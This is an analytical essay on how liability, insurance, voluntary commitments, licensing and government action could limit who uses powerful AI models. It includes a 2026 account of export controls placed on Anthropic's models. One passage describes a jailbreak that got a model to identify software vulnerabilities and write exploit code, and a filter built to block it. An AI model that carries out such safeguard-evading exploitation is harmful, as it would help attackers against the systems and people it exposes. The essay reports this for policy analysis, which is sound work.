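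Insurance would do very little to prevent the $10 trillion catastrophe. Even $100 billion of cover, the annual limit on payouts under the US terrorism insurance scheme, would raise the expected payment only from $50 million to $60 million. An insurer facing a loss far beyond its means has the same weak incentive to prevent it as the developer. Weil concedes this and proposes that insurers disclose their assessments of extreme risks, with public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. Many precautions, such as better security against model theft, should reduce both ordinary and extreme harm.

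Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried since 2025 to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, and they see this as a sign of how uncertain and disputed the risks are. But Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London now back policies for losses from chatbot errors. These policies are much narrower than cover for anything a customer might do with a model would be.

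Weil replies that insurers have often covered new technologies, including satellites and nuclear reactors, before there was a record of losses. If insurers still refused to cover AI misuse, a law requiring insurance would act as a ban. Even if they agreed, they would in effect decide which models a developer could release and to whom. Compulsory insurance is therefore a mandate on developers, although the premium also acts as a financial incentive.

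Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer that nobody can successfully sue has no liability to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance alone probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause.

### Sharing the bill among rivals

Under Friedman's proposal, if a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky it was, and might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The United States already has a similar arrangement for nuclear power, in which the operators of all licensed reactors can be charged after an accident at any one of them.

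Five developers worth $500 billion each could pay $2.5 trillion between them, a quarter of the harm in the $10 trillion example. Their combined expected loss would be $250 million, instead of $50 million for one developer. This is an improvement but still far below $1 billion. The fivefold increase fits Weil's estimate that making several parties liable would raise the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten.

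The responsible developer would still expect to lose only $50 million. Its rivals would bear the other $200 million, so the scheme works only if they can persuade or force that developer to be more careful. Friedman expects the companies to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share safety tools. But a company is unlikely to show its customer list to a competitor, and an agreement to refuse certain customers could also become a way to restrict competition. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law for genuine safety agreements.

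A formula based on computing power and revenue would reflect little about how carefully a developer chooses its users, so a company that vetted everyone could owe as much as one that vetted nobody. The scheme would affect access only if the formula rewarded good checks, and somebody would have to measure how good those checks were.

A developer might also take more risks if its rivals would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before the others contribute. That company would then be no better protected than it is now, when the public bears the rest of the cost.

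### Does a developer have to pay for a user's crime?

All these schemes require a court to find a developer liable first. Ramakrishnan describes American regulation of AI development before release as weak, which leaves ordinary injury law as the main constraint. That law has no general rule that a developer must pay for whatever its users do.

A victim would normally have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. According to Weil, the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, such as a check the developer skipped or a warning it ignored, and can't just argue that the developer should never have built or released the model.

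It is also harder to hold a developer liable when a user deliberately commits a crime, because courts are often reluctant to blame one party for another's crime. They may do so if the crime was foreseeable and reasonable care would have prevented it. A developer that has published tests of how well its model can attack computer networks would struggle to show that such attacks were unforeseeable, but it could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable.

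The first major group of lawsuits over general-purpose AI models doesn't settle whether liability could replace rules on access. In several of them, the plaintiffs blame a chatbot for a user's suicide rather than for a user's attack on someone else.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. American courts already apply it to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and Weil argues that they could extend it to training and releasing unpredictable AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a model bill, not yet law, that would impose strict liability on the leading developers. The bill would also cancel contracts that make others cover a developer's losses, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury.

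Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it gives more weight to a risky activity's benefits to outsiders. A strictly liable developer pays for harm to strangers but earns nothing when a user protects them. Suppose a volunteer would pay $20 for access and use it to prevent $1 million of damage to others. If the developer expects even $30 of liability from admitting that volunteer, it will refuse. A court applying negligence could consider that benefit when deciding how strictly the developer should have checked users.

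Liability can discourage work that prevents greater harm. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a law review note on climate lawsuits, describes how the US Forest Service sets small, controlled fires to clear the dead wood that feeds large ones. The agency is usually safe from lawsuits over how it fights a fire that is already burning, but more exposed if a controlled fire escapes, so it may set fewer of them. A developer that gives defenders access to a dangerous model is in a similar position. It may be sued if one of them turns out to be an attacker, but probably not if it refuses a volunteer who would have fixed a flaw that later shut down a hospital.

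## Will developers choose to accept limits?

A developer can accept limits voluntarily by joining a scheme in which it promises to test its models, vet its customers or submit to audits. Governments and customers may then take membership as a sign that the company is careful. That is reasonable only if joining is a greater burden for a careless developer than for a careful one. If the burdens and benefits are the same for both, both will join or neither will, and governments and customers can't use membership to tell them apart.

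### Who joins a voluntary scheme?

Suppose joining costs any developer $2 million in paperwork and audit fees. A careless developer also has a 40 per cent chance of being expelled after the auditor finds serious failings, which would cost it $20 million in lost business. On average, joining costs a careful developer $2 million and a careless one $10 million. If membership is worth more than $2 million but less than $10 million, only careful developers would gain by joining.

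| Benefit of joining | Value | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster approval | $1 million | −$1 million | −$9 million | Neither |
| Government contracts | $5 million | +$3 million | −$5 million | Only the careful |
| Legal protection | $15 million | +$13 million | +$5 million | Both |

The values are invented, and any of these benefits could be worth more or less. The scheme separates careful developers from careless ones only if the benefit is between $2 million and $10 million, and that range depends on the audit. If the auditor had only a 5 per cent chance of finding the failings, joining would cost the careless developer $3 million, so both would join for the $5 million in contracts.

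A benefit may also be worth more to one kind of developer than the other. Protection from lawsuits, for example, matters most to a company that expects to be sued. If this protection were worth $1 million to the careful developer and $12 million to the careless one, only the careless one would join.

Even when a scheme attracts both careful and careless developers, so that membership is weak evidence of who was careful to begin with, a strict audit can give the careless ones a reason to improve. In this example, joining brings a benefit of $15 million, and the careless developer could fix its failings for $6 million. Under the strict audit, it would gain $7 million by fixing them and joining, but only $5 million by joining as it is. Under the weaker audit, it would gain $12 million by joining without changing anything, so it would have no financial reason to fix them.

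Governments need working tests before they can reward good results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a proposed US federal framework that includes outside audits and a "procurement gate". It argues that the proposal reads as a list of obligations, but that these must be met in order and depend on prerequisites the proposal doesn't state.

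### A licence that careless developers would not buy

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* uses an entry fee to keep out developers whose models fall short. Each developer that pays the fee must choose a licence from a menu before it sees how its model performs in a test. Each licence specifies how much the developer may charge for its service, depending on the test results.

A developer that fails the requirement can't expect to recover the fee from any licence the regulator allows. At least one of these licences must earn more than the fee for a developer that meets the requirement. The regulator doesn't have to inspect the model's inner workings.

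The same method could test a developer's checks on its customers. Suppose the regulator requires a check to admit fewer than one impostor in ten. The regulator charges the developer $15 million to enter, sends it 27 false applications, and lets it earn $250 million only if it rejects them all. A developer that admits one impostor in ten has about a 5.8 per cent chance of passing, so it expects to earn $14.5 million, which is less than the entry fee. One that admits one in a hundred has a 76 per cent chance and expects to earn about $190 million.

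The paper's experiments used the same fee and maximum, as plain numbers rather than dollar amounts, to test models that classify pictures of birds. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water. A developer could not recover the fee for a model that relied on the background. The licence for a model trained not to rely on it grew to the maximum as the number of test pictures increased.

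The paper proves that a regulator can separate developers perfectly only if any random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. Suppose a rule requires a check to admit fewer than 10 per cent of fake companies and fewer than 10 per cent of fake individuals. One check admits 2 per cent of the fake companies and 14 per cent of the fake individuals, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a developer that chose between them at random with equal probability would admit 8 per cent of each group on average, and would comply.

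A developer that used a mixture of the two checks would expect to earn the average of what each check would earn under any licence. If neither check can recover the licence fee, the mixture can't either, so the regulator must either exclude a developer that complies or admit one that doesn't. Limiting the average across companies and individuals avoids this problem, but then a good result for companies can hide a bad one for individuals. Long checklists of separate requirements are therefore hard to enforce this way.

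The mechanism also assumes that developers judge their own chances correctly. A sincere optimist, like the developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, would pay the fee and enter. The test would probably deny it any income, but only after it had entered. Although developers can choose to stay out, the regulator must be able to stop them from selling without a licence.

### What developers gain by signing the EU's code

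The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, offers a legal benefit to developers that sign it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to document them and follow copyright law, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. Developers that sign the code can show that they meet these duties by following it. Those that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance another way.

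Signing the code also affects enforcement. The European Commission, which can now fine developers, said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code and that it might ask other companies for more information. It also considers commitments under the code when it sets fines. The precautions the code suggests for the most capable models include staged access, such as opening an API to vetted users first or initially withholding the model's weights.

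OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

Whether a company signs the code is weak evidence of how careful it is. The code covers copyright as well as safety, so a company might refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to dangerous users. Signing adds less work for a careful developer, because it already does much of what the code requires. But a careless developer will also sign if it expects the Commission to check very little, since following a published code is simpler than inventing another way to comply.

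### Promises made at the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence offers its signatories no comparable legal benefit. President Trump and six technology executives signed it on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president. The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX rather than xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

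The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, none of which sets rules on who may use a model. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and report the findings to an independent board committee.

On December 3, the White House announced dates for these steps. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and are to announce by then how they will put their internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

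Outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it's harder to tell whether the auditor is strict. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. By choosing a lenient auditor, a careless company could therefore meet the December deadline as easily as a careful one.

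The accord isn't legally enforceable either. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, so signatories have little reason to fear that he would respond to a broken promise with a law. They may worry more about state legislators and Congress. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a law on safety audits, California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering a bill that includes many of the accord's principles.

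Companies made similar promises to the Biden administration in July and September 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public record matched what they had promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over 50 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, which matters for access because a thief with the weights can run the model without passing any check. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Outsiders therefore couldn't confirm that the companies had kept their promises, but the low scores don't prove that they broke them.

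### Private regulators that compete for business

If companies are poor judges of their own promises and governments lack the expertise to check them, a third party could do it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the required results and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch later. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

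The government might require, for example, that a model not make it easier for a terrorist to develop a biological weapon than it is without AI. Private regulators would design tests and decide what developers must do to pass them. A government panel of experts would license regulators whose methods it judged good enough, and would keep reviewing those methods. Private regulators would have a financial reason to invent better tests, which Hadfield and Clark think civil servants lack.

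In principle, the regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on strictness, because each must achieve the results the government sets to keep its licence. But developers would prefer a regulator that let them admit more customers. Suppose a private regulator could earn an extra $20 million a year by being lenient, and the government had a 25 per cent chance of catching it. The threat of losing its licence would deter it only if the licence was worth more than $80 million.

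Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and give two examples of private checks that failed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were largely protected from liability for their errors, and the government did not formally oversee them. Before two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, US aviation authorities relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and underfunded their oversight of the company.

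Five or ten private regulators should be easier to supervise than 1,000 companies, and competitors might report a regulator that cheats. But very few developers build the most capable models, and Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies building a particular kind of AI could not support a competitive market of regulators. If a private regulator has only six large clients, losing one could ruin it, so each client has considerable power over it.

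The government must also be able to see bad results. For self-driving cars, it can count crashes and compare regulators within a year or two. But a lenient regulator of biological risks might have a perfect record for a decade, because attacks are so rare. The government would then have to judge the tests themselves, which would take much of the expertise it hoped to get from the regulators.

Developers must also have no way to avoid the system. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) separately proposes a national register of advanced models and penalties for businesses that buy access to unregistered ones. Developers would register to keep their customers, and the government could quickly halt the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

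### The cost of restricting access alone

A careful developer may still refuse to limit access to its models if its rivals don't limit theirs. Imagine two developers that each earn $100 million. Vetting customers costs $10 million, and a developer that vets alone also loses $30 million of business to its rival. Attacks using their models cost each developer $25 million in lawsuits and lost trust unless both vet.

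If neither developer vets, each makes $75 million. If both vet, each makes $90 million. If only one vets, it makes $35 million and its rival makes $105 million. Each developer makes more by not vetting, whatever the other does, so both end up with $75 million.

Car makers faced a milder version of this problem. In 1956, Ford promoted safety features and offered seat belts for an extra $9, but *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) reports that the campaign gave Ford no competitive advantage. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his colleague Robert McNamara "is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". Customers have even less reason to pay for customer checks than for seat belts, because the checks mostly protect strangers rather than the buyer.

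Companies sometimes restrict access on their own, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models in early 2026. It could do so partly because no rival was yet selling an equally capable model.

Developers could agree with each other to limit access, but competition law makes that risky. The White House accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, and report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development.

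### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. If its safeguards fell behind, it would have to pause, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it dropped this unilateral commitment. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company now publishes regular risk reports.

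Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the paused developer would be less able to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that a single company would struggle to meet some of the strictest requirements, such as protecting a model from the most capable governments.

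The first argument is strongest for a developer with close rivals, because its customers can easily switch to them. It is weaker for a developer that is well ahead, because its pause would delay the most dangerous abilities for everyone. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in reaching this conclusion.

Critics saw the change as evidence that voluntary promises fail when they become hard to keep. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitment. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. Anthropic announced the change openly, but a promise that a company can withdraw at any time gives its rivals little reason to match it.

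### How a rule can help companies invest in safety

A binding rule could solve the two developers' problem. If the law required both to vet their customers, each would make $90 million instead of $75 million, so both should support the rule. Economists call such a rule a commitment device, because it lets each company rely on the other to do its part.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find a similar effect between companies that work on the same product. A developer builds a general model and invests in making it safe. An application company then adapts the model and can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company or both.

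In the simplest example, revenue equals the safety of the final product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows what happens if the companies split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety the developer provides | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Application company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
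| Application company must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and application company 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The floor of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than it would be with no rule. The developer knows that the application company must reach 0.49 to sell anything and can barely afford to do so alone, so the developer stops investing. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. Lower floors change nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest.

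Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the developer and the application company both get a share of the revenue, some weak floor on the application company backfires. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

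A strict safety floor on the application company alone makes the product safer, but the developer takes all the profit. With floors on both companies, the product is twice as safe as with no rule, and both earn a third more. They couldn't achieve this with an informal promise, because once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the application company would do best to stop at 0.75. That would leave the developer with a profit of 0.125, less than it would have made without the deal.

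The same could happen when a developer sells its model through another company's platform. If a law required only the platform to vet customers, and set a low standard, the developer might spend less on its own safeguards. A law that covered both companies would prevent this.

The model gives less reason to expect companies to accept limits that protect outsiders, because it assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. If customers paid nothing extra to protect outsiders, neither company would invest in their safety without a rule. A weak floor could not then make matters worse, but a strict one would cost both companies money, so they would have no financial reason to welcome it.

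## What happened when governments decided who could use a model?

In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers before anyone else. Only the restriction on Anthropic was legally binding, but both companies complied.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
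|---|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump orders a voluntary review of new models | Executive order that leaves developers free to decline |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to chosen partners | Company's own decision |
| June 12 | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone | Binding, under export law |
| June 26 | Commerce lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again | Exemption from the June 12 rule |
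| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers | Government request |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the June 12 rule | End of the binding restriction |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to general users | Company's own decision |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 reaches general users | Government approval that no law required |

### A review that developers could decline

The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer planned to give it to "other trusted partners". News reports often described this as 30 days before public release, but the public might wait much longer.

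Under the US executive order on early government access to frontier AI models, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts the order with the regimes in the European Union and China. The order relies on incentives to get developers to take part in the review, and they do not need the government's approval to release a model. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) notes that developers might still face pressure through government purchasing.

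The order also states that nothing in its section on the review authorises compulsory licensing. But another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days offline

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, three days after releasing the two models, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic turned both models off for all customers.

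Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that worked on Fable. The administration held that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

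On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 regained access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Mythos 5 therefore returned before the model designed for the public, even though it had fewer safeguards. One likely reason is that Anthropic had already vetted Mythos users, so the government could check them by name. The exemption also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, whose access now depended on their employer instead of their nationality.

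Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 27 that Fable still needed clearance from the Pentagon and the NSA. Commerce lifted the controls on both models three days later, and general users got Fable back on July 1. Mythos 5 has never been on general sale. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the rest of its partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic made several changes to get access to its models restored. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new automated filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

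### A new use of export law

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a particular company it needs a licence because its product might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

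Nobody had used these powers this way before. Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only model weights. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it had none.

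The letter's geographical reach was also new. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the steps the Act requires for identifying an emerging technology, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public. In the same letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had got a chance to fix the problem first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that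 other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

### Was Fable more dangerous than other public models?

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June 12 letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence to the company only verbally. The technique mainly involved asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws.

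Anthropic later reported that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them could do it.

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who now works for an AI security company, read an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis (Winnipeg Free Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics also wrote to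 the administration to express concern (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*).

These comparisons are good evidence that the flaws Fable found in the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because a technique that gets a model to do one blocked task might, with more work, get it to do others that weaker models can't. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of attacks, despite thousands of hours of testing. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

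So most of the public evidence came from a company that wanted its product back on sale. If the government knew something more alarming, such as that a foreign intelligence service was already trying to use the technique, it did not disclose it. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought public information about the models' ability to attack computers provided some factual basis for the fear of foreign military use. That supports taking precautions with a model like Mythos, but it doesn't explain why a minor jailbreak of Fable required a worldwide restriction within hours.

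### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

Nationality is a crude way to predict who will do harm, because most foreigners are harmless and some attackers are citizens. In the thousand-user example, 990 defenders together gain $4.95 million from access and 10 attackers each do $500,000 of harm. If 40 per cent of the defenders and 60 per cent of the attackers are foreign, barring foreigners leaves 594 defenders, who gain $2.97 million, and four attackers, who do $2 million of harm. The net benefit is $970,000, compared with about $3.96 million for a check that passes 90 per cent of defenders and 10 per cent of attackers.

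If foreigners also made up 40 per cent of the attackers, the rule would do no better than turning people away at random. Even if every attacker were foreign, the rule would yield only $2.97 million, because it would still exclude 396 defenders.

The rule made more sense against foreign intelligence services than against ordinary criminals, since most people who work for those services are foreign. But a spy agency can steal an American's account or pay an American to open one. The rule also treated a Canadian hospital's security team the same as a Russian military hacker.

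A company may have to exclude its American users as well, because it can't tell which users are American. An account typically shows an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which proves nationality. A German engineer in Texas looks the same in these records as an American colleague. If Anthropic had guessed users' nationalities and been right about 99 per cent of accounts, it would still have misjudged 10,000 in every million.

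Many requests also come through other software, such as a company's sales or programming tools, which send requests to Fable for whichever employee is using them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee's use of a model through such a tool may count as an export. Anthropic would therefore have had to check the passports of its individual users and get its business customers to check their own staff. It could not do that in 90 minutes for a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

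The total shutdown also cut off the people who were using the models for defence. Axios reported that developers found automated work frozen partway through. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that allied countries had no guarantee of access to the strongest models even after Commerce lifted the controls. When asked whether such restrictions undermined American efforts to build an AI coalition with allies, a State Department representative said that technological dominance was compatible with protecting critical technologies.

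### OpenAI's twenty customers

OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before releasing it. On June 26, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. The main model, Sol, was OpenAI's most capable yet for cybersecurity. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI named. OpenAI itself said only that it had told the government which partners were participating.

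OpenAI objected to this kind of access process as a "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the limit because it thought doing so was the best way to reach a general release within weeks. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

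OpenAI's tests gave some support to both sides. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own, which put it below the company's highest threshold for cyber risk. But OpenAI conceded that such tests can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases.

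The Commerce Department cleared the public launch after CAISI ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. The model began rolling out to the public on July 9 (Quartz, 2026), 13 days after the preview started.

No law required OpenAI to wait. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The Center for American Progress argues that the voluntary steps had nonetheless become licensing in practice. OpenAI had reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, since Commerce had just taken two of its main rival's products off the market.

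### What the government could do that a company couldn't

A company's access tiers bind only its own customers, and the company can loosen them whenever it likes. A government can restrict a model even if the developer objects. Anthropic had to comply with such a restriction, although it argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a widely used product and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

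A government can also act on secret intelligence that companies don't have, and it can impose the same limit on every developer at once. A shared limit would keep a careful developer from losing customers to a less careful rival. But the June 12 letter applied only to Anthropic. GPT-5.5 remained on sale, although by Anthropic's account it could find the same vulnerabilities. The letter put one company at a disadvantage without removing the ability that had caused the alarm. The House members asked Commerce whether it had tested all models against the same standard.

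Officials may have had an innocent reason for treating Anthropic and OpenAI differently. Fable was already on sale when they learned of the jailbreak, so they could limit access only by recalling it, whereas OpenAI could still change its launch plans. A review before release, as in the June 2 order, is much less disruptive than a recall because nobody depends on the model yet.

### The trusted partner list

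The executive order also invited developers to work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get a powerful model before the public does. Early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order does not define who qualifies. In July, The Next Web, drawing on CNBC's reporting, wrote that the partner lists of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme would need explicit government approval in future.

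A place on the list can be worth a lot of money. A bank that gets a model that finds software flaws a month early can repair its systems before attackers have anything as good, and a software company can build products with the model before its competitors can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested in September 2026 that membership might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but reported widespread confusion about the programme.

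The administration finished its framework for the review by August 1 and discussed it with leading developers on August 4, but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the thresholds, the models covered and the list of trusted partners would also stay private. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on the day of the meetings that it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

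Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this secrecy favours the largest developers, because the White House mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings. The disadvantage is probably greatest for a company whose models are approaching the state of the art, since it can't tell when the review will start to cover it. Developers of open-weight models lose less, because the framework exempts them.

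In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked President Trump to publish the framework. They said the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share how the review works (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the two groups that led the effort, published the letter.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and thieves could use a full list of partners to work out where to look for the newest models. But the government could publish the conditions for joining without creating either risk. Anthropic publishes what evidence applicants for its own access tiers must provide, without revealing which companies it has admitted.

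Published conditions would also make favouritism easier to detect. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access to the newest model, with no law, process or oversight. She had grounds for concern because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of AI. The Pentagon had labelled the company a security risk, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued.

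None of this shows that the June directive was a punishment. Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, and the government also delayed a model from OpenAI, with which it had better relations. But a government that wanted to hurt a developer could reject its partners or slow its reviews. Without published criteria, outsiders could not distinguish this from a judgement about security.

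### Criteria, notice and appeal

Both companies objected more to the process than to the idea of government limits. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. OpenAI wanted the same process for each new model.

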